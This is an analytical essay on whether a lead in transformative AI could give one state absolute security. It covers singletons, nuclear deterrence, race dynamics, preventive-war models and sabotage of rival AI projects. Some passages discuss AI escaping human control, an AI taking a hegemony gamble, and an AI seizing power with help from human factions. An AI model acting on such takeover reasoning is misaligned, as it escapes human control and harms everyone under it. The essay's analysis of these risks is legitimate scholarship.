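# Whether transformative AI could make absolute security attainable rather than self-defeating

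## The maxim about absolute security and the argument that AI could overturn it

A state or other actor has absolute security when no one else is able to do it serious harm. This goes further than deterrence, which persuades enemies not to attack but leaves them the means to do so. Henry Kissinger, later US secretary of state, gave a classic warning against pursuing absolute security in *A World Restored* (1957), a history of how European diplomats rebuilt order after Napoleon. He wrote that one power's desire for absolute security "means absolute insecurity for all the others". Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now think that the first state to build a system far more capable than any human could dominate the world. Such a state might not need to care how insecure everyone else had become.

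### What Kissinger's sentence claims

Kissinger divided international orders into legitimate and revolutionary ones. He called an order legitimate when all the major powers accept its framework, meaning that they agree on which arrangements are workable and which aims and methods are permissible in foreign policy. They may think the framework unjust, and they may still go to war, but they fight over adjustments within it. An order becomes revolutionary when a major power finds the framework itself oppressive, as Germany did after the Treaty of Versailles.

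Kissinger allowed that a revolutionary power's motives may well be defensive and its fear sincere. He pointed out that every sovereign state feels threatened to some degree, but "nothing can reassure" a revolutionary power. Treaties and guarantees don't satisfy it because they leave the opponent standing, and it would feel safe only if the opponent were neutralized. Diplomats can still meet, but neither side can offer anything the other could accept.

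However, a state's fear does not always match the danger it faces. The international relations scholar Arnold Wolfers (1952), in *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol*, distinguished objective security, the absence of threats to what a nation already has, from subjective security, the absence of fear. He noted that some weak and exposed nations felt safer at the time than the United States did. Absolute security is an objective condition, so a state could reach it and still be afraid.

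Kissinger argued that one state's absolute security leaves the others with no security, because governments have to plan for what other states can do as well as what they intend. If nobody can hurt state A, nobody can punish it for attacking state B, so B's independence depends on A's goodwill. B may live quite comfortably on those terms. Wolfers guessed that Canadian policymakers saw no threat in American intentions, though the United States had ample power to harm Canada. But a state that relies on another's good intentions has no protection if those intentions change. Kissinger concluded that in any settlement that all the powers accept, each has only relative security, and that a state can get absolute security "only through conquest".

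This reasoning leaves out a mostly passive kind of invulnerability that Robert Jervis (1978) described in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. It protects a state without giving it any means of threatening others, as when territory is much easier to defend than to take. If every state had it, no state's safety would make another less safe. Kissinger's sentence is true of security that a state gets by being stronger than the rest, which is the kind an AI lead would bring.

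People use the maxim to make two different claims:

- **The insecurity claim:** when one state seeks absolute security, the others become insecure.
- **The self-defeat claim:** their insecurity comes back to harm the seeker, who ends up less safe than before.

Kissinger's sentence contains only the insecurity claim, which a sufficiently ruthless government could accept and still seek absolute security. The philosopher A. D. Lindsay, whom Wolfers quoted, claimed that the search is self-defeating, writing that the search for perfect security "defeats its own ends". Kissinger came close to this elsewhere in the book, where he wrote that the quest for absolute security leads to "permanent revolution". He had in mind victors who impose a punitive peace to keep a beaten enemy weak. They lose the ability to appeal to principle and have to rest their position on force, and the effort may even improve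 the enemy's relative position. His argument is about legitimacy, while the more common argument for why making others insecure makes a state itself insecure is about weapons.

### How insecurity comes back: the security dilemma

John Herz (1950) named the mechanism in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. It starts from what scholars call anarchy, meaning only that groups live side by side with no higher authority over them all. Each group worries about attack and gathers power to protect itself. Its neighbours cannot tell what the power is for, since, as Wolfers put it, the power to resist looks much like the power to attack. They feel less safe, prepare for the worst and gather power of their own. Their countermeasures tend to cancel what the first group gained. It may then arm again, and the cycle can continue even if no group wants war.

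Jervis explained this oddity by comparing states with householders. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars, but states seldom have an equivalent. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet, the British objected that it could only be an offensive weapon. The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis agreed that the German fleet was an instrument against Britain, but he added that the British often overlooked how their own fleet put Germany's colonies and trade at risk in every quarrel.

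Scholars disagree about how severely the security dilemma constrains states. Jervis argues that this varies. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could take a relaxed view of trouble on the Continent, while Austria, surrounded by strong powers, could not. Sebastian Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. Wolfers thought states could not escape it in theory but could to some extent in practice, mainly by keeping their own demands for security moderate. The dispute matters less here because a state that wants absolute security has already given up moderation.

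The security dilemma explains why other states want to respond, but not whether their response does any damage. Jervis expected that if a state became invulnerable by being more powerful than most others, the more vulnerable states would grow apprehensive and acquire more arms. How much those arms help them depends on how far behind they are.

### The argument from an AI lead

Both Kissinger and Wolfers left an exception. Kissinger thought a state could reach absolute security by conquest, and Wolfers ruled it out "unless a country is capable of world domination". That exception must have seemed to have little practical importance in the 1950s, but a change that Kissinger described in his 1968 essay *Central Issues of American Foreign Policy* widens it. He observed that a state could once gain overwhelming superiority only by taking territory, so limits on expansion also protected the balance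 of power. Technology had changed this. China, he wrote, gained more military power by acquiring nuclear weapons than it would have by conquering all of Southeast Asia, and it did so inside its own borders.

AI is the latest candidate for such a shift, and the discussion of it uses four terms that are easy to run together.

*Transformative AI* is AI of any design that changes the world's economy and military power at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that AI able to do most cognitive tasks as well as the most competent humans could have effects at least that large. In a 2023 survey they cite, more than half of 2,778 experts saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most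 tasks.

*Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice.

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough to secure one's preferred outcomes against all rivals and to keep that position indefinitely. The phrase comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). One participant in Katja Grace's online reading group on the book, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), described it as enough advantage for complete world domination, which requires much more than being ahead. In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries even if it became a thousand times more productive. A great power starts from a far larger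 base and would need a far smaller multiple. Christiano expected a decisive advantage only if AI capabilities jumped quickly, and above all if the jump surprised the rest of the world.

A *singleton* is Bostrom's term for a world order with a single highest decision-making agency, which may be a state, an alliance, a world government or an AI. One may form if whoever holds a decisive strategic advantage uses it. It need not be a tyranny, and another member of the reading group pointed out that some singletons would hardly interfere with the rest of society. A singleton bears directly on the security dilemma because Herz's circle starts from groups with no higher authority over them, and a singleton is a higher authority. Rendall and colleagues describe this as a change from anarchy to hierarchy, and add that the AI itself might end up at the top if it escaped human control.

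With these terms the argument against the self-defeat claim takes four steps. Each is open to a different test.

1. *Earlier quests for absolute security harmed the seeker because rivals were able to respond.* They armed, formed alliances and fought. The test is historical: what undid the states that tried?
2. *Rivals were able to respond because power was roughly equal.* The usual word is parity, and it does not require equal size. It means that each rival, alone or with allies, can impose unacceptable costs on the other. The same history tests this step, and lopsided cases are the most useful, since they show what happened to strong states whose rivals could do little.
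3. *A lead in transformative AI could end parity.* This depends on how large a lead could grow and on whether rivals could offset it. Nuclear weapons make the step a steep one. Kissinger wrote in 1968 that no foreseeable level of forces, even with full missile defences, could prevent damage worse than that of the two world wars. An AI lead would have to reverse that, which means removing every rival's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack.
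4. *So a state with such a lead could leave every other state insecure and suffer no harm in return.* The self-defeat claim would fail while the insecurity claim stayed true. Here the test is whether the winner would in fact be secure, and against whom.

Someone could accept all four steps and still think that no government should try, because the attempt would not be worth its risks.

The conclusion in step 4 follows only if "because" in the first two steps means "only because". If parity was one of several reasons why the search for absolute security went badly, ending parity would leave the others in place. Wolfers suggested a possible one when he wrote that in a state that had achieved world domination, the insecurities and fears would be "internalized", and probably magnified. Kissinger's "permanent revolution" is another, since a power that rules by force alone has to keep using it.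 Neither man offered much evidence, so these remarks are better read as hypotheses than as findings. But they do not depend on a rival of equal strength, so an argument about parity cannot refute them.

The argument also concerns a state that already holds the lead, and leaves out the years when rivals can see the lead coming and are still strong enough to act. Rendall and colleagues think the mere possibility of one country taking over the world this way could set off an intense security dilemma.

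### How demanding the word "absolute" is

A state that wants to be safe this year can settle for a small risk. A state that wants to be safe for good cannot, because small risks compound. Let *h* be the chance that something does the state fatal harm in a given year. Its chance of getting through that year is 1 − *h*, its chance of getting through two such years is (1 − *h*) × (1 − *h*), and its chance of surviving *T* years is

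(1 − *h*)^*T*

if the risk stays the same throughout. The results fall off faster than most people expect:

| Risk per year | Survival over 100 years | Over 1,000 years | Over 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically nil |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Most governments would consider a one-in-a-thousand yearly risk of destruction excellent security, but a state that faced that risk for a thousand years would be more likely to perish than survive. To have a 90% chance of lasting that long, it must hold the yearly risk to about one in 9,500. Wolfers observed that each further increment of security requires a greater sacrifice of other values, until the gain no longer justifies it. The table gives some idea of how many increments absolute security would take.

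If the yearly risk stays constant at any level above zero, the chance of surviving indefinitely is zero. To avoid this, the yearly risk has to keep falling, and fast enough. If it started at 0.1% and halved every century, the chance of surviving indefinitely would settle at about 82%. The word "indefinitely" is therefore important in the definition of a decisive strategic advantage, because a lead that lasts a few decades lowers the risk for those decades, and then the old rate returns.

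The risk *h* also covers every source of fatal harm, and a lead over rivals removes only the part that comes from them. For illustration, if a state faced a yearly risk of 0.1% and other states accounted for three quarters of it, eliminating them as a threat would raise the state's chance of lasting a thousand years from 37% to 78%. The remaining quarter, from civil war, accident or its own AI systems, would continue to compound.

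## The view that an overwhelming AI advantage would make absolute security attainable

Those who think absolute security could become attainable expect an AI lead to give one actor the means to deal with every source of danger, including revolt at home and weapons not yet invented. Nick Bostrom explained how a lead might turn into permanent supremacy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States to get such a lead, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wanted a coalition of democracies to hold it. Realist scholars of international relations offer a reason any great power would want one.

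### How a lead could become a singleton

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), Bostrom wrote that a singleton could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, internal or external, and control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. An actor that can prevent every such threat has something very close to absolute security by definition, so the view needs an argument that an actor could get into that position.

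Bostrom allowed that a singleton could form peacefully, for example if support for one grew after a catastrophe, much as the League of Nations and the United Nations grew out of the two world wars. But he also described a technological route, in which one agency gains a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology and uses that lead to keep others from catching up, especially in the technologies its security depends on.

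Nick Bostrom described how AI could produce an overwhelming advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014). The process begins with an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems become good enough at AI research to build better systems, which then build better ones. Bostrom called the point at which a system's own work drives most of its further improvement the "crossover". Before the crossover, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world. Katja Grace pointed out in her reading group that rivals are therefore probably improving at a similar rate. After the crossover, the leading project can pull away.

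Some simple arithmetic shows why the speed matters so much. Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader, *L* months behind, and AI capability doubles every *d* months. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

2^(*L*/*d*)

A six-month lead makes the leader about 19% more capable than its rival if capability doubles every two years, twice as capable if it doubles every six months, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. This gap shrinks if growth later slows while the rival is still six months behind, so the leader has to turn its advantage into something lasting while the advantage is large.

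Paul Christiano's doubt that a billion-dollar team could outgrow the world's militaries assumes that resources keep roughly their present value. In the same discussion, he said that if AI research suddenly became the most important resource, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90% of them, though he did not think this very likely. Another participant suggested in reply that a project would not need to outproduce the whole world if it could overcome the armed forces of the leading countries.

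AI systems now do a good deal of the work that Bostrom described as a future possibility. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of an intelligence explosion are arguably visible in the role of AI coding agents in AI engineering. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that in four years models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. But AI can write most of the code without driving most of the improvement, so this does not show that any company has reached the crossover.

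An actor with a decisive advantage may also choose not to use it. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to take over the world. Bostrom attributed this kind of restraint largely to features of human organisations, which dislike large gambles, have moral scruples, disagree internally and are often unsure whether a plan would work. One member of Grace's group argued that the American government would probably have declined a gamble with a 50% chance of global hegemony and a 50% chance of destruction, while an AI with no aversion to risk might accept it. The argument that a decisive advantage leads to a singleton is therefore more convincing when the AI itself holds the advantage than when a government does, because a government might hesitate to use it.

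If a singleton formed, it would end arms races and wars between states by removing their causes. Bostrom treated an arms race as a coordination problem that independent states may be unable to solve, and noted that arms races are costly even when no war follows. A singleton could forbid the weapons, verify that nobody built them and protect those who complied, so states would no longer need to arm against each other. Bostrom imagined a superintelligent machine that did little more than guarantee security.

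Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form. His main historical evidence was the long growth of political units from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organisations. The trend is real, but it fits a future of several large blocs about as well as it fits a single authority. He did not recommend that one country create a singleton by force, and warned that trying to do so against opponents with significant power could be costly and dangerous. He hoped that a singleton created in advance could prevent, among other outcomes, a state or elite group using a decisive technological lead to harm everyone else.

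### Aschenbrenner's case for a commanding lead

In a series of essays published in June 2024, Aschenbrenner argued that the United States and its allies must reach superintelligence first, and that a short lead might be decisive.

He argues that superintelligence would give its owner the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers, all better than the best humans and working day and night. They might compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Factories run by robots would then turn the new designs into equipment in quantities that no ordinary economy could match. The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, expect a similar acceleration in technology generally if AI development continues without an agreement to slow it.

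Aschenbrenner used the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had time to dig in. The American-led coalition had no clear advantage in numbers, but it was twenty to thirty years ahead in technology such as guided munitions, sensors and stealth. By his figures, the ground war lasted 100 hours, and 292 coalition soldiers died, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq more than 3,000. If military technology advanced ten times faster than usual, a lead of two or three years would be equivalent to the coalition's. Aschenbrenner thought even a few months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, because they might separate systems at roughly human level from systems far above it.

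Iraq had no nuclear weapons, however, so the Gulf War cannot show what would happen to a nuclear-armed rival. Aschenbrenner thought the advantage would probably hold against such a rival too. He suggested that better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could cross the border undetected and sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile that survived. He offered these as plausible projections, and whether they would work is an engineering question.

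Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, distinguish "subnuclear dominance" from a "strategic monopoly". A state with subnuclear dominance could subdue its adversaries, for example with a cyberweapon that destroyed critical infrastructure, but they could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with a strategic monopoly would also have overturned the nuclear balance and would control its rivals' fate. Absolute security requires a strategic monopoly, but Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison supports only subnuclear dominance.

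*Superintelligence Strategy* compares a nation with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs, though it predicts that rivals will sabotage each other's projects before any nation gets that far. Grace's group had already argued over that example. One member presented the conquests of Cortés and Pizarro as proof that a few hundred men with superior technology could defeat millions. Others replied that disease accounted for much of the Spanish success and that large numbers of local rebels joined the Spanish. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for forecasting AI progress, answered that an AI trying to take over would also find human factions to work with. His answer defends the conclusion but concedes that technology alone did not win those wars.

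Aschenbrenner wanted a lead of about two years so that the leader could "cash in" part of it and spend the time making its AI safe. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China and other adversaries a deal rather than try to conquer them. They would accept rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous AI in return for a promise of noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits. His precedent was the nuclear nonproliferation system, in which the United States offered help with civilian nuclear power in exchange for restraint and backed the arrangement with its military strength. He rejected agreeing on a treaty before one side had won, arguing that cheating would be too easy and falling behind too dangerous.

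Aschenbrenner worried about who would win the race to superintelligence. A dictator who had it could police a population with obedient machines and never need to fear a mutiny or popular uprising. He thought this could remove nearly all the threats that have historically brought dictators down. He therefore saw the permanence that makes such power attractive as the reason to keep it out of the wrong hands.

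### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Amodei proposed a related plan in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one, by securing its supply chain and limiting its adversaries' access to advanced chips. The coalition would use the lead to achieve robust military superiority. It would also share the benefits of AI with a growing number of countries in exchange for their support, until its remaining adversaries found it better to accept the same bargain than to keep competing.

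Amodei called this an "entente". The physicist Max Tegmark reports in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that others have privately called the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China", and he considers it contrary to American security interests. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence*, which praises Amodei's essay, also describes it as envisaging that AI might secure the long-term hegemony of Western democracies. But robust military superiority falls short of a strategic monopoly. A coalition with the better armed forces would still not be absolutely secure if it could not stop nuclear retaliation.

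Amodei still aims for a democratic lead, but he has since written more about the danger that the winners themselves could pose. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power" and doubted whether its institutions were mature enough to wield it. According to the news site The Decoder, his central demand was that democracies use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. This demand rules out some of the ways a winner might make itself safe.

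In May 2026 his company, Anthropic, again addressed the competition with China, presenting two scenarios for 2028. It argued that democracies must lead in AI and that they already have a substantial lead in compute, the processing power needed to build the strongest models. Their task, it said, is largely to avoid squandering that lead. Anthropic sells AI models and has an interest in limits on its competitors, and The Decoder notes that critics have accused it of stoking fear to obtain them. This doesn't refute the argument, but it is a reason to want independent evidence of the size of the lead.

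*Policy on the AI Exponential*, another 2026 essay, contains Amodei's clearest warning about dangers within the winning side. He thinks that intelligence confers so much power, and AI is improving so quickly, that a range of dangerous actors could seize power by surprise. An automated drone army might obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would refuse. He therefore wants autonomous weapons to answer to courts, legislatures and senior human commanders. These proposals would make a powerful democracy safer for its own citizens and its power harder for any one leader to use.

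### The realist version

Offensive realism, which John Mearsheimer set out in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), is a theory of why states would want such power even if none of them were aggressive. Mearsheimer assumed that states live in anarchy, that all great powers have some ability to attack, that no state can be sure of another's intentions, and that states want to survive and act rationally to do so. He concluded that a great power should keep gathering power until it dominates, since a state with no equals has the least to fear. *Structural Realism in the Modern World*, a reference article on Baripedia, summarizes the theory as holding that states seek hegemony because it is the most reliable way to be secure. Defensive realists such as Kenneth Waltz argue instead that a state usually does better with just enough power to be safe, because seeking more provokes other states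 to combine against it.

Mearsheimer did not think a state could dominate the whole world, because armies cannot easily cross oceans to conquer another great power. The most a state could realistically hope for was to dominate its own region and keep rivals from dominating theirs. He allowed one unlikely exception, for a state with such clear nuclear superiority that it could devastate its rivals without fear of serious retaliation. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to provide almost exactly this ability.

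In *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system* (2019), Maurizio Tinnirello applied Mearsheimer's offensive realism to AI, arguing that AI could bring global hegemony within reach and replace anarchy with hierarchy. If Tinnirello is right, the only reason the states in Mearsheimer's theory have not sought absolute security on a global scale is that they could not get it, and they would seek it once a technology made it feasible. Their rivals would do the same, with more to lose from coming second than in any earlier contest.

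Slenzok objects in *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism* that offensive realism treats national survival as an absolute goal and neglects economics. Governments have limited resources and trade security against other things they value, as Wolfers also observed. Offensive realism may therefore explain well why some leaders would be tempted by an AI monopoly, but overstate how much they would give up to get one.

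### What has to be true

All these versions share four assumptions: the winner's lead is large enough to neutralize nuclear weapons, the lead lasts, the winner controls its AI, and the winner stays united.

Bostrom thought that a singleton could be "perpetually stable" if surveillance and other security technologies let it stop internal challenges before they grew. He also noted that other technologies, such as cryptography, could make central control harder. By his definition, even a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach. A rival may also not need to repeat the leader's work. Rendall and colleagues cite writers who think that espionage would make any advantage short-lived, and Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that security at American laboratories was so poor that China could steal the key methods or a finished model.

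The assumption that the winner controls its AI is in tension with the assumption of a large lead. A very fast intelligence explosion makes a lead of a few months enormous, but it also leaves only those few months to find out whether the systems do what their builders intend. Aschenbrenner's answer was to have a longer lead and use part of it for safety. But each month used this way lets the rival narrow the gap. If capability doubles every month and the rival does not pause, a three-month pause cuts the advantage of a leader that starts six months ahead from a factor of 64 to a factor of 8.

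A coalition has particular difficulty staying united. If its members all control the decisive systems, each may still be able to seriously harm the others, so the coalition is absolutely secure only while they remain allies. If one member controls the systems, the other members depend on its goodwill just as the coalition's defeated rivals do, though these members probably have better reason to trust it. The coalition also needs the loyalty of the company that builds the systems.

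### What would happen to the losers

Kissinger's maxim raises an obvious moral objection, that one state gains absolute security by making all the others less secure. Defenders of an AI lead reply that the losers were never very safe. In a world of rival nuclear powers, a small country's safety depends on several governments acting sensibly and on their warning systems not failing. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose a race to superintelligence, describe the failure of nuclear deterrence in the long run as a statistical near-certainty. A winner that ended that danger might leave the losers better off, even though they could no longer defend themselves against the winner.

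Whether the other countries would be better off under a dominant winner depends on whether the winner is less likely to destroy them than continued rivalry is. Suppose that under rivalry a country faces a 0.1% chance of destruction each year, which gives it a 90% chance of surviving a century. If a dominant winner removed this risk completely, the country would gain as long as the chance of the winner destroying it over the same century was below about 10%. If the yearly risk under rivalry were 1%, the threshold would be about 63%. So the more dangerous someone thinks nuclear deterrence is, the less trustworthy a winner they can accept. This calculation counts only destruction, and a people that survives under foreign control may still think it has lost something it would have fought for.

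Bostrom wrote that a singleton could contain a great variety of independent groups, as a liberal democracy does, and that its inhabitants might choose its policies. But he also noted that a world of separate states limits the damage any one of them can do. People can leave a badly run country, neighbours can overtake it or intervene, and its reformers can point to better-run societies as examples. These checks would not help the inhabitants of a bad singleton, though a good one might preserve diverse societies within itself to lower the risk.

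The deals that Aschenbrenner and Amodei describe are meant to make a good winner more likely and to give the losers a reason to accept it. Both offer the losers a share of AI's benefits, and Aschenbrenner's adds a guarantee of noninterference. The losers would have to trust that guarantee even though nobody could punish the winner for breaking it. Rendall and colleagues report a suggestion that advanced AI might help countries make binding commitments, but a state that could rewrite its own systems could presumably undo such a commitment unless someone else had the power to stop it.

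## The view that the pursuit defeats itself before the advantage arrives

The leading state would need months or years to build its systems, and it would have no decisive advantage during that time. Its rivals would still have armies, hackers and nuclear weapons, and they would have little reason to trust its guarantees, since nobody could enforce them after the race. Several writers expect the rivals to use this interval to stop the leading state. If these writers are right, a state that sought absolute security through AI would first face the old problem of rivals with comparable power, and could end up with a war or a wrecked AI programme.

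### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) oppose such a race without disputing its advocates' premises, and ask what else must be true if those premises are right. They take no position on when superintelligence might arrive.

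The advocates must assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, including a way around its rivals' nuclear deterrents. They must also assume that governments are rational, understand what superintelligence could do and put their own survival first. A government without these beliefs would have no reason to hurry. But the assumptions apply to every government. If officials in Washington conclude that a Chinese superintelligence would leave them at China's mercy, officials in Beijing should conclude the same about an American one while China's nuclear deterrent still works.

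Katzke and Futerman think that a rival in this position might attack. It would not want a full nuclear war, which would be as bad for it as losing the race, but it might judge that it could strike data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons without starting one. It would have to attack early, because the advocates themselves assume that nobody could threaten the leader once its system worked. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Players don't face the real consequences of war, so the game is better evidence about the incentives than about what a government would do.

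A rival could also steal the leader's research or the file of numbers (the "weights") that makes up a trained AI model. If poor security allows this, the rival keeps pace and the decisive advantage never appears. Once security is good enough to prevent theft, the rival can stop the leader only by force. Such security also tends to concentrate the work in a few guarded places, which makes the work easier to destroy in one attack.

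Katzke and Futerman identify three ways a race could avoid a serious risk of war, and they find fault with each. The rivals might not have noticed what superintelligence could do, but then they are not racing and there is no need to beat them. The leader might hide its progress, but its construction sites, energy use, supply chains and staff would probably give it away. Or the rivals might hold back from attacking because they expect to win, but then the race is too close for anyone to spare time for safety.

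Katzke and Futerman's reply about unaware rivals works only against people who want to race because others are racing. Both authors model states as defensive realists do. A state of the kind Mearsheimer described would want superintelligence even if no one else had thought of it, and would be glad that its rivals were unaware. Their argument is therefore stronger against Aschenbrenner, who feared that China would build superintelligence first, than against a government that wants to dominate.

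Katzke and Futerman think a state must get past three barriers to win: war, losing control of a system more powerful than any army, and a takeover of the country by the few people who command that system. These dangers come one after another, so the chance of surviving all three is the product of the chances of surviving each. A state with a four-in-five chance of getting past each one would get past all three only about half the time.

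This changes the kind of game the rivals are playing. Many people think of an arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and both end up worse off. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. Because victory is so dangerous, each state would rather that nobody raced than win alone, and it races only if it expects the other to. They illustrate this with made-up payoffs, which for one of the two states are:

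| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| The state races | 2 | 1 |

Suppose the state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*. On average, holding back is worth 10*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Holding back is better whenever *q* is above 1/9, so a state could be quite suspicious of its rival and still choose restraint.

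This result depends heavily on the value of winning alone, which is set at 2. If it were 8, the state would need to be at least 33% confident in its rival. If it were more than 10, racing would be best whatever the rival did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Aschenbrenner expected the winner to have time to make its AI safe and then offer its rivals a settlement, so he would presumably put the value above 10. The disagreement over which game applies is therefore a disagreement about how dangerous victory would be. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding shared risks such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

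States can still end up racing in a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction. A government that cared only about its own survival would build superintelligence, accepting the 10% risk to avoid the 20% one.

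### Why a rival might prefer war to a deal

A threatened rival could try to negotiate before attacking. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) and Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explain why negotiation can fail even when both governments are sensible.

Fearon started from the fact that war is wasteful. If two evenly matched states fight over something worth 10 and each loses 1 in the war, each can expect to end up with 4. Any division that gives both more than 4 is better for both than war. Rational states should therefore fight only when something stops them from finding such a deal or keeping it.

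One obstacle is the commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself now not to exploit its strength later. The rising state can promise generous terms, but no higher authority will hold it to them, and it will have less reason to keep them once it is stronger. The declining state may then choose preventive war, which is war begun to stop a rival from becoming stronger. It may do so even if it doesn't believe the rival plans to attack, as long as the peace it would have to accept in ten years is much worse than what it could get by fighting today.

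Powell showed that the size and speed of a shift in power determine whether concessions can keep the peace. A rising state can make concessions to keep its rival from attacking, but it can only hand over what it has now. If power shifts slowly, a concession each year can be enough. If power shifts by more in one step than the two sides would save by not fighting, no concession is large enough.

To apply this to AI, suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1 a year, which they currently split evenly. Each year counts for 0.9 as much as the year before, so the whole prize is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. The rival has a 50% chance of winning a war fought today, and the winner would keep everything, so war is worth 5 to the rival, minus the cost of fighting, *c*.

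If the rival waits, the most that the leader can concede is the whole of this year's prize, which is worth 1. Next year there is a probability *r* that the leader gains a total advantage and uses it, leaving the rival nothing. Otherwise the even split continues, and half the prize from next year onward is worth 0.9 × 5, or 4.5. Waiting is therefore worth

1 + 4.5(1 − *r*) = 5.5 − 4.5*r*

War pays only if 5 − *c* is greater than this, which means that *c* must be less than 4.5*r* − 0.5.

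| Chance *r* that the leader gains and uses a total advantage | Value of waiting | War pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 3.25 | 1.75 |
| 20% | 4.6 | 0.4 |

If *r* is below about 11%, war is not worthwhile even if it brings no losses. A rival certain of being overtaken would accept war losses as great as four years of the whole prize.

The example also shows what it means for the pursuit to be self-defeating. Suppose *r* is 100% and each side loses 1 by fighting. The rival attacks, and the leader can expect 5 − 1 = 4 from the war, compared with 5 if the even split had continued. A leader that foresaw this would do better not to start, provided it could convince the rival that it had not.

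Nuclear weapons change the result considerably. A rival would lose at least 5 in a nuclear war that destroyed everything it hoped to win, and no value of *r* would justify that. A rational rival would submit rather than start a war that was certain to become nuclear. But a limited strike might not escalate to nuclear war. Suppose the rival loses 0.5 from the strike itself and would lose another 10 in a nuclear war. If it is certain of being overtaken, the strike is worthwhile as long as the chance of escalation is below 35%. If *r* is 50%, that chance must be below 12.5%, and if *r* is 20%, the strike is not worthwhile even with no chance of escalation.

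The example assumes that war settles the matter for good, which is a very large simplification. A strike on data centres may only delay the leader. Suppose again that *r* is 100%, but that a strike buys one more year of the even split before the rival faces the same choice. The strike is then worth 0.5 − *c* this year plus 0.9 × 1 for the next, compared with 1 for waiting. Striking is better only if *c* is below 0.4, a tenth of the earlier limit. The limit is the same if the rival strikes every year. So a threatened state would need a form of interference that had a low *c* or did lasting damage.

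The value of *r* is also debatable. The leader could lower it by reassuring its rival, and Fearon himself doubts that it would be high. Rendall and colleagues report his view that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from superintelligence.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that if one state made a bid for sole dominance, its rivals would disable its AI projects, using the easier methods first. They might covertly spoil a training run or openly damage the infrastructure. Each great power would know that its rivals could do this, so none would dare to try for a monopoly. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD).

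The comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose, because under MAD a state retaliates after an attack, whereas under MAIM it acts before the danger has fully developed. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) likens this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

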